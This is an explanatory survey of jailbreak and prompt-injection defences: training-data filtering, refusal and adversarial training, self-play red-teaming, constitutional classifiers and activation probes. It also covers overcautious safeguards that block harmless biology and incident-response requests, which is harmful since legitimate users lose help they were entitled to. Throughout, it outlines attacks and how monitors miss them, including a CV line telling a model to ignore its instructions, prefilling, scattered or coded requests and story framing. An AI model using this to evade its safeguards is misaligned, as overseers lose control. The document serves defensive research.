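Some researchers have tried to stop prompt injection by building the missing boundary around the model. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to assess job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The model may follow this line even though the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system.

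David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection inside the model. Blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can reword them in endless ways. He recommends ordinary software limits on what the model can do, and cites the rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A model that reads a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger could not use. The email might still mislead the model, but its author would gain very little.

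This works because the system serves one person and reads text written by another. The applicant is trying to use the recruiter's authority. In a jailbreak, however, the attacker is the user. Someone who asks for help with a dangerous pathogen is not using anyone else's authority, and reducing the model's privileges to that person's level still lets them ask questions and read the answers, which is all they need for this kind of misuse.

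Limiting an agent's tools can help when the harm depends on the developer's own systems. An agent without network access cannot attack a company over the network, whoever instructs it. But if the agent writes working attack code, the user can copy it and run it elsewhere. To prevent misuse by limiting privileges, a developer has to decide which users to trust with which abilities, as some do by restricting their strongest models to vetted customers.

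### Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

The closest counterpart to removing a class of software flaw is keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Even if a jailbreak makes the model willing to answer, the model cannot recall facts it never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data filtered to keep them from learning about biological weapons. The filter first searched every document for terms from a list that another language model had drawn up from papers on sensitive biology. A small classifier then decided whether to remove documents that contained two or more of the terms. Over 90% of documents never needed the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document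 that the word list caught.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because choosing the longest option was right 46% of the time on the original four-way test. When the filtered models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of performance on subjects outside biology.

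The filtering was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of biology, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after ordinary training. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text wore away this safeguard, but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

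For open-weight models, that is a large improvement on safeguards that a user can easily strip out, but it is still limited. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps of training could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the benchmark and the collection of papers behind it cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous data might be harder to obtain. Users cannot freely retrain the weights of a hosted model, so the main benefit there is that a successful jailbreak reaches a less knowledgeable model.

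An attacker can get around this by supplying the knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as readily as unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may gain little from having a model repeat it. That is reasonable for a small model answering factual questions, but less reassuring for a model that could read twenty papers and then diagnose a failed experiment, which is closer to the sustained help that developers worry about.

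Nobody can tell from models of this size how well the method would work on frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered version answered half the benchmark's questions correctly, and did not train them to hold conversations. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that remained.

Filtering also seems to work better for some harms than others. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. It may be hard to apply to cybersecurity, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary skill at programming and finding bugs, which a developer could hardly remove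 without damaging the product.

When the filter works, it also makes the model less useful to some legitimate users. Part of the benchmark covers the viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells, so a model that can only guess at the answers is less useful to someone developing a gene therapy. The filters were also deliberately broad. In the final stage of training, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while adding the classifier cut that to 4.96%, so the classifier would have kept nearly half of the documents that the word list alone discarded at that stage. A better classifier could reduce unnecessary removals, but it could not help a scientist who needs the knowledge that the developer wants to remove.

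The method's main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it receives in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of hosted models could use this to their advantage by connecting the model to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted user is asking. The developer would still have to decide whom to trust, but the model itself would not contain the database's contents for an ordinary user to extract with a jailbreak.

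A developer can reuse a training-data filter for the next model, but not a finished activation probe. Mistakes in the filter, however, are much slower to correct. If it misses a dangerous topic, updating it does not remove what the model has already learned, so the developer may have to train again or rely on other safeguards. By August 2025, several leading developers had said they filtered their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they had tested the result.

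## Training the model itself to resist

If a developer leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, it has to train the model not to share it. The basic method is refusal training, in which the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to make those refusals more likely. Some versions also include a harmful answer to each request and train the model to make that answer less likely. The developer adds ordinary conversations to the training data so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

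Refusal training changes a model less deeply than its behaviour suggests. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models by training each on about 1,500 harmful examples, and the models kept their general abilities. Users of a hosted model can only look for prompts that the refusal training did not cover.

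In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues gave extra refusal training to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The share of plain harmful requests it answered fell from 8.6% to zero. The success rate of prefilling, an attack that supplies the first words of the model's answer, fell from 48.8% to 13.5%. But the success rate of PAIR, the rephrasing attack, rose from 8.9% to 14.3%.

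### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. Its standard form is a min-max problem:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ of L( f_θ(A_δ(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a harmful request and yᵢ is the refusal the developer wants. A_δ(xᵢ) is the same request after an attack, where δ specifies the attack, for example the characters in a suffix. The loss L is high when the model f, with weights θ, gives the refusal a low probability. The inner maximisation finds the attack that makes the current model least likely to give the refusal, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses under that attack.

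Nobody can search every possible prompt, so developers approximate the solution with a loop. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used this one:

1. Run an attack program against the current model and add 200 attacked prompts to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from ordinary data.
3. Train the model on them.
4. Attack the updated model and repeat.

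Most of their models were classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, because it is easy to define a successful attack on a classifier. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually held steady or improved.

The method assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones the loop finds. Howe and colleagues tested that assumption on models they had trained against GCG suffixes. These models also resisted BEAST, a weaker program that writes suffixes differently. When GCG put its string nine-tenths of the way through the prompt, the larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted the string when it came at the start of the prompt.

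### Attacking activations instead of prompts

Searching for attack prompts also takes a lot of computation. In Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, R2D2, which trains a chat model on freshly computed GCG suffixes, used about 6,500 times as much computation as plain refusal training. Their own approach, latent adversarial training, used nine times as much as plain refusal training.

Latent adversarial training skips the prompt and alters the model's activations directly. Call the layers up to some point f and the remaining layers g. The attacker adds a small change δ to the activations and the developer then trains against it:

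- Attack: choose δ, with size at most ε, to minimise L( g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer )
- Defence: choose θ to minimise L( g(f(x) + δ), refusal )

Activations are continuous numbers, so the attack can follow the gradient to a damaging change instead of trying one token after another. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once and added a similar attack on the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. Training against these attacks reduced PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 8B to 3.3% and prefilling's to 6.8%.

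This approach assumes that many differently worded jailbreaks push a model's activations in similar directions, so that covering those directions also covers prompts nobody has written yet. The assumption is broader than one about suffixes, but it can still be too narrow. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier versions pushed the model towards one fixed harmful answer or suppressed refusal, which mostly produces direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and answers in other languages.

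Their alternative learns up to 512 changes at an early layer and measures how each one shifts a later layer, averaged over many harmful requests. These average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the attack maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This favours shifts that are large and different from one another. For example, two identical shifts of length 1 give a norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. The search doesn't need an example of a harmful answer as a target.

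Chen and colleagues tested the result with seven published attacks. The largest improvement over earlier methods was against CodeChameleon, which hides a request in code. Each cell below shows that attack's average score for harmful help (higher is worse), followed by the share of harmless but borderline prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
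| Original model | 23.3 / 5.6% | 22.3 / 10.0% | 25.9 / 1.2% |
| Method of Sheshadri and colleagues | 19.9 / 21.5% | 19.2 / 38.4% | 22.8 / 4.7% |
| Method of Chen and colleagues | 6.3 / 12.5% | 8.3 / 19.5% | 8.9 / 4.2% |

Variety seems to explain the gain. In a further test on Qwen2.5, the 64 most dissimilar changes protected the model as well as all 512. But the seven attacks all predate the defence, so none was designed to beat it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that adding a change to the activations explores only the region around the model's normal state.

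Circuit breakers (Zou and colleagues, 2024) also work on activations but don't simulate an attack. The developer trains the model so that, whenever it starts producing harmful content, its activations move away from those that would normally continue the answer. On harmless text, the training keeps the activations unchanged. Harmful output then tends to break down into nonsense, however the attacker elicited it. The method doesn't depend on the form of the prompt, but it does depend on harmful answers sharing internal patterns that the training examples cover. The evidence for it has weakened. Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers and eleven other defences with adaptive attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, found that circuit breakers only reduced the rate of harmful answers to disguised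 requests from 30.3% to 29.7% on Qwen2.5 7B.

Liu and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training. It stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their version of Llama 3 8B still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The two tests used different prompts and slightly different models, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully than their own. Even so, a developer could not tell from the original result how much less useful the method would make a model.

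### Training a model to reason about the policy

In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first gives a model a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and asks it to reason about how the policy applies. Another model, which is also given the policy, selects the good examples. OpenAI then trains on these examples with the policy text removed, so that the model must learn to recall the rules unprompted. In a second stage, a judge with access to the policy scores new answers, and the model learns from the scores.

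This approach assumes that a model that understands why something is harmful will recognise it in an unfamiliar disguise. The defence doesn't depend on the form of the attack, but the model must still work out what the user is after, and the policy must cover it. An attacker who splits a project into innocent-looking questions may get past a model that reasons well about each one.

There is little evidence of the method's effect on its own. The AI Security Institute's experts once needed minutes to find a biology jailbreak and later needed hours. The institute lists the method among the measures companies had added by then, but companies had also added monitoring models and got faster at fixing reported jailbreaks, so the timings don't show how much any one measure helped. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, but the two models differ in far more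 than one training method, so this gain doesn't show the method's effect either.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to resist attacks with and without a private reasoning step. Without it, the model answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts that had been made to look harmful, compared with 93.6% for the full system, which also had extra training on ordinary conversations. That training may explain part of the difference, so the evidence about reasoning is indirect, but it suggests that reasoning may help most by preventing needless refusals.

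### Training against an attacker that learns

Fixed attack data stops being useful once the model has learned to resist it. Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam generates new attacks throughout training by having one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request to get past the defences, and the defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model then scores the exchange. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if it gets the defender to refuse one of those, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

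With π_A for the attacker's strategy, π_D for the defender's, and r for the judge's score of a prompt and its answer, the basic game is

min over π_A of max over π_D of E[ r(prompt, answer) ]

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe against every prompt if the game reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, which scores 0, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could gain by switching to it, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. However, "safe" here means only that the judge rates the answer as safe, and real training stops well short of an equilibrium.

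On Qwen2.5 14B, Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of a standard collection of disguised harmful prompts from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training a comparable model on fixed attacks lowered it only to 50.5%. Training the defender alongside the attacker also made the attacks more varied. No tactic appeared in more than 30% of them, whereas an attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. But X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may be why it helped much less against X-Teaming.

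### Whether larger and more capable models resist better

If models became harder to jailbreak simply by getting smarter, much of this work would soon be unnecessary. Howe and colleagues tested models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and found that, without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. When the models classified film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, a model about fifty times larger than another was easier to attack. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

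Adversarial training made the benefit of size more consistent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, and they resisted attacks better when the attack string moved to an unfamiliar position. However, each round took so much more computation that they used more overall. They kept any initial advantage in robustness over smaller models but did not increase it.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation used for attack and defence. For a model of any given size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. Larger models took more computation to attack relative to the computation used to train them, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. That forecast is based on classifiers attacked by programs that never changed, which is very different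 from a person attacking a frontier chatbot.

Panfilov and colleagues varied the attacker as well. They matched language models against each other in more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with four attacks that imitate how people write jailbreaks. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, and found that the difference in ability between attacker and target predicted the result well. Their median curve is

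logit(success rate) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79, where δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). An attacker that scores 62% on the test should succeed about 5% of the time against a target that scores 85%. If the attacker improves until it also scores 85%, its success rate rises to about 31%.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast from this that human red-teamers will become less effective as models surpass them. The AI Security Institute is more sceptical. It measured models' robustness to attacks by people in a public competition and compared it with their scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. Capability by this measure accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies notes that the trend was positive but small compared with the fortyfold difference he attributes mainly to companies' investment.

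Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the attackers. GCG's search requires no understanding of the target. The language models in Panfilov and colleagues' study had to outwit the target, which gets harder when the target is smarter. People in a competition can invent tactics that neither kind of automated attack would try.

Safety training explains much of the variation in vulnerability that capability does not. Panfilov and colleagues found that capability explained 83% of the variation among their target models, but only after they excluded four early Llama models that were far more robust than their test scores predicted. They suspect the cause was Meta's safety training, including Llama 2's tendency to refuse too much. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The institute's plot mixes models from companies that invested very different amounts in safeguards, which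 would obscure a modest effect of capability. Together, the studies suggest that capability helps a model learn from safety training and resist weaker attackers, but does not replace the training.

Recent models give little reason to expect steady progress. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Robustness did not improve consistently from one version to the next. Disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adjusted after each failure.

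Attackers will also get better models. On Panfilov and colleagues' curve, an attack's success depends only on the capability gap between attacker and target, so improving the target doesn't help if its attackers improve equally. The forecast for human red-teamers assumes their ability stays fixed, but people can download a strong open-weight model and remove its refusals, which gives them a much more capable assistant each year. Since those models trail the frontier by months on some tasks, the gap may never grow very large. A hosted model that stays in service without further training would become easier to attack over time.

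### What a developer can reuse

The trained weights are the most perishable part of this work. Chen and colleagues' method, for example, produces a small set of add-on weights that fits only one model. A developer that trains a new model from scratch must repeat the safety training, and must add suitable requests to cover each new harm domain.

Attack data lasts only slightly longer. Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to jailbreak one target often do poorly against newer ones. The plain requests that attackers start from are more durable, because they describe the harm rather than a way of disguising it. Harmless requests that look suspicious are also durable, because developers will need them for as long as safety training causes needless refusals.

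The training recipe carries over best to new models. Howe and colleagues used the same training loop on models that differed in size by a factor of more than a thousand, and a developer can replace the attack program inside it when a better one appears. Developers can likewise reuse a written policy for deliberative alignment on the next model after some revision. But the published experiments on latent training and self-play used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so it is still uncertain how well those recipes work on frontier models.

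Self-play's use of one model as both attacker and defender should age particularly well, because the attacker automatically becomes more capable whenever the defender does. A separate attacker model would fall behind unless the developer kept replacing it. The judge does not improve automatically, but Liu and colleagues showed that a developer can upgrade it separately, getting better results on 8 of 11 safety measures by switching to a newer judge. Developers will have to make such upgrades, because training rewards the model for any harmful answer that the judge fails to recognise.

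## Input and output classifiers trained from written rules

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have other models check the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described how Anthropic builds such checkers. They had first tried training the guarded model on successful attacks, but what it learned did not reliably carry over, for instance from prose to code.

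The classifiers learn from examples that language models generate from a written list of rules, called a constitution, with a forbidden half and an allowed half. In the chemical-weapons example, the forbidden half covers acquiring, producing or weaponising any "Schedule 1" chemical, a category defined in the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The allowed half includes school chemistry, cleaning products and the chemistry of baking. It also includes serious crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier has only one kind of harm to detect.

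### From rules to classifiers

The developer turns the constitution into a working safeguard in six steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, writes requests across all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Automated tools multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, wrapping them in known jailbreaks and combining these changes. This is called augmentation.
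4. The developer adds a large pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers, which Anthropic collected from contractors.
5. The developer trains one language model to classify prompts and another to classify answers.
6. The developer chooses the score above which each classifier blocks.

Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples generated from the allowed half of the constitution improved robustness by over 40%. A classifier that cannot distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

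The input classifier reads the prompt and predicts whether it is harmful. It also blocks prompts meant to set up a code with the model, since a coded answer might get past the output classifier.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses the threshold. Its training loss is

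L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE( y, p(harmful | t₁, …, t_k) ), summed over every token position k

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. For a harmful answer, the penalty is 2.3 for an estimate of 0.1 but only 0.1 for an estimate of 0.9, so the classifier learns to flag harmful answers early. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far, because the system cannot undo a decision to stop.

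Some harmful text can still reach the user before the system stops the answer. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, this happened in 1.17% of cases.

### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. The first was a prototype that bug bounty participants attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. But it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

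The second system was much more practical. Its classifiers, built from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added 0.38 percentage points to the share of real conversations refused and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On a set of chemical-weapons jailbreaks, they cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. The set included techniques absent from the training data, but it was fixed. The paper therefore showed that one system could resist determined people and that another was affordable, but not that any single system was both.

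Sharma and colleagues also used a simple calculation to argue that an imperfect barrier can prevent most of the harm. Suppose making a weapon takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded model, the attacker completes each step 95% of the time and finishes about 8% of the time. With the guarded model, they assume that the attacker gets a full answer on 60% of steps and a partial answer on the rest, which is good enough half the time. The chance of finishing then falls by a factor of roughly 100,000.

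They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that a real attacker could often recover from a failed step by asking again. The illustration also treats the steps as independent, which is wrong for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, the kind of attacker Anthropic built the classifiers to stop.

### Checking the whole exchange

Further testing at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found weaknesses in this design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through harmless text, and the input classifier let the prompt through. Others got the model to answer in substitute language that made sense only alongside the question, but the output classifier had no access to the question.

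These disguises also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found this only partly reassuring, because the large difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

The solution was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt, then checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer. It needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well in this role. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

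Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight target questions. Testers found 13 in the old system over 695,000 queries and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate is about half as high, but at the old system's rate testers would have found only about four in 226,000 queries, so finding two could easily be luck. The time it took to find the worst jailbreaks gives slightly more evidence of improvement. Four jailbreaks of the old system got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak of the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

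### Cheap checks before expensive ones

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. It screened all traffic and passed on the roughly 10% it flagged as suspicious. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

This system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. But a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself, so the screening contributed less than a factor of two.

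The next step was to replace the screening classifier with an activation probe. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so a probe only has to combine them:

p(harmful at token t) = σ( W · ψ_t + b )

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

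Training a probe to score a stream of text is awkward, because the label applies to the whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that shared opening towards 50%, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw score over 16 tokens, written z̄, and weight each token's loss by

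w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_k), summed over every scored position k

A token with an averaged score of 3 gets about 150 times the weight of one with a score of −2. The probe is therefore barely penalised for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily penalised for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more legitimate scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than combining two text classifiers, because their mistakes were less correlated. OpenAI's prompt and answer checks for cybersecurity seem to miss many of the same cases as each other, so a probe may be more useful as an extra layer than another model reading the same text.

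In the final system, a probe monitored every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sent about 5.5% of them to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then combined the two scores for those exchanges, giving the probe's score slightly more weight. The table compares all four designs, with the compute used by the old pair set to 100.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Real traffic refused |
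|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and credible, but the drop in refusals is less clearly a result of the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the old classifier pair refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop must have come from something else, such as better training data or different thresholds.

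The robustness figure for the final system is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of testing. But bounty participants had not found one for the system with two text classifiers either, and experts outside the bounty later broke that system with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Similar systems at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

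Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for cyber misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is clearly high or low; otherwise, a language model classifies the prompt. With Flash as that model, the combination had a lower measured error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Google has since drawn on these findings to deploy misuse probes on Gemini.

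The probes were fragile when the input changed. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands. Another that scored short windows and kept the highest score missed only 3%, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

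Attacks written as stories were harder to catch, getting past the researchers' preferred probe 42% of the time and past Flash 21% of the time. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

OpenAI's fast first classifier checks only the topic, while Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts. Identifying a topic is easier than detecting a jailbreak attempt, but a topic filter sends every legitimate biology question to the second stage, which uses more compute.

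All three companies have settled on a lightweight check followed by a more thorough one, because nearly all traffic is harmless and thorough checking takes a lot of compute. Both facts will probably still hold after today's jailbreaks have stopped working, so the layered design is a good candidate for a durable contribution.

### Moving the method to cybersecurity

Written rules are easier to apply when few ordinary users need anything close to the forbidden content. This is mostly true of chemical weapons but not of hacking, where defenders do much of the same work as attackers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was therefore a demanding test of such rules.

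SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic trained the new classifiers on "violative cyber exchanges" and attacks from automated red-teamers. These were familiar kinds of training data, but the system handles flagged requests differently, passing them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user (The Hacker News, 2026). Users whose requests are wrongly flagged therefore get a weaker answer instead of none, so Anthropic can tolerate more false positives.

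Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
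| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

Two of these boundaries are hard for any classifier that works from text. Anthropic says high-risk dual-use work is legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing it and with what authority. A classifier cannot determine either from text, even with more training data.

The other difficult boundary depends on what competing models can do. Finding a certain kind of flaw moves from the high-risk category to the low-risk one once several widely available models can do it. Anthropic therefore has to keep revising this rule even if Fable 5 never changes. The chemical-weapons rules are more stable because they refer to a treaty's list of substances, but they may not cover dangerous substances the list omits.

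### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin and not the dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

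Before restoring Fable 5 after a suspension in June, Anthropic retrained the classifier to stop a technique reported by researchers at Amazon. The new version blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Although Anthropic used a general method to retrain the classifier, the change was a patch against a particular attack.

The low refusal rate of the weapons classifiers did not carry over to Fable 5. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic says that Fable 5 falls back to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That upper limit is a hundred times the 0.05% of traffic that the probe-based system refused. The comparison is loose, since a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, but the difference is large. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute,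 a security training organisation, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 rerouted routine work on incident response and forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as benign.

The classifiers seem to catch undisguised cyber work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because the classifiers keep sending the tasks to Opus 4.8. These results provide little evidence about whether the classifiers catch attackers who hide what they are doing.

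Biology provides better evidence that the method is reusable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then narrowed the block over several weeks. Its staff rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but gave no figure for how many it missed. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

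Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic chose a wider margin for it because its cyber abilities had grown. The new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Better classifiers let a developer narrow the margin, but more capable models give the developer reason to widen it again, so this work may never be finished.

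### Whether a small classifier can judge a stronger model

A classifier has to be much cheaper to run than the model it guards, so it will usually be less capable. This may not matter much if recognising a harmful answer is easier than writing one. Anthropic guarded Claude Opus 4 with a classifier built from the much smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged no better than the cheaper Flash. Pro missed more attacks but wrongly flagged fewer harmless security questions, which suggests that the two models differ in caution as much as in ability. But the smallest model tested, Flash Lite, missed 55% of attacks in very long prompts, compared with 6% for Flash.

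Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers made more mistakes on expert material, wrongly flagging 1.5% of chemistry questions from a standard exam-style test but 26% from GPQA, a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, and caught more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate. This supports their view that the problem is a lack of capability. It also means that a developer cannot keep the same small classifier as the guarded model advances.

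Disguised answers may become a bigger problem too. Sharma and colleagues suspect that their output classifier did well on unfamiliar jailbreaks partly because those jailbreaks produced poor answers, which looked more suspicious. A more capable model would probably write better answers under the same disguise, and might use a disguise that a weaker classifier cannot interpret.

Activation probes partly avoid this problem because they read the internal state of the stronger model they guard. If that model can decode a disguised request, its activations may reflect the request's meaning even when a separate classifier cannot decode it. But a probe still needs correctly labelled training examples. In Cunningham and colleagues' main experiments, the labels came from a classifier built from the same model that the probe guarded, so these experiments do not show what happens when the labels come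 from a weaker model.

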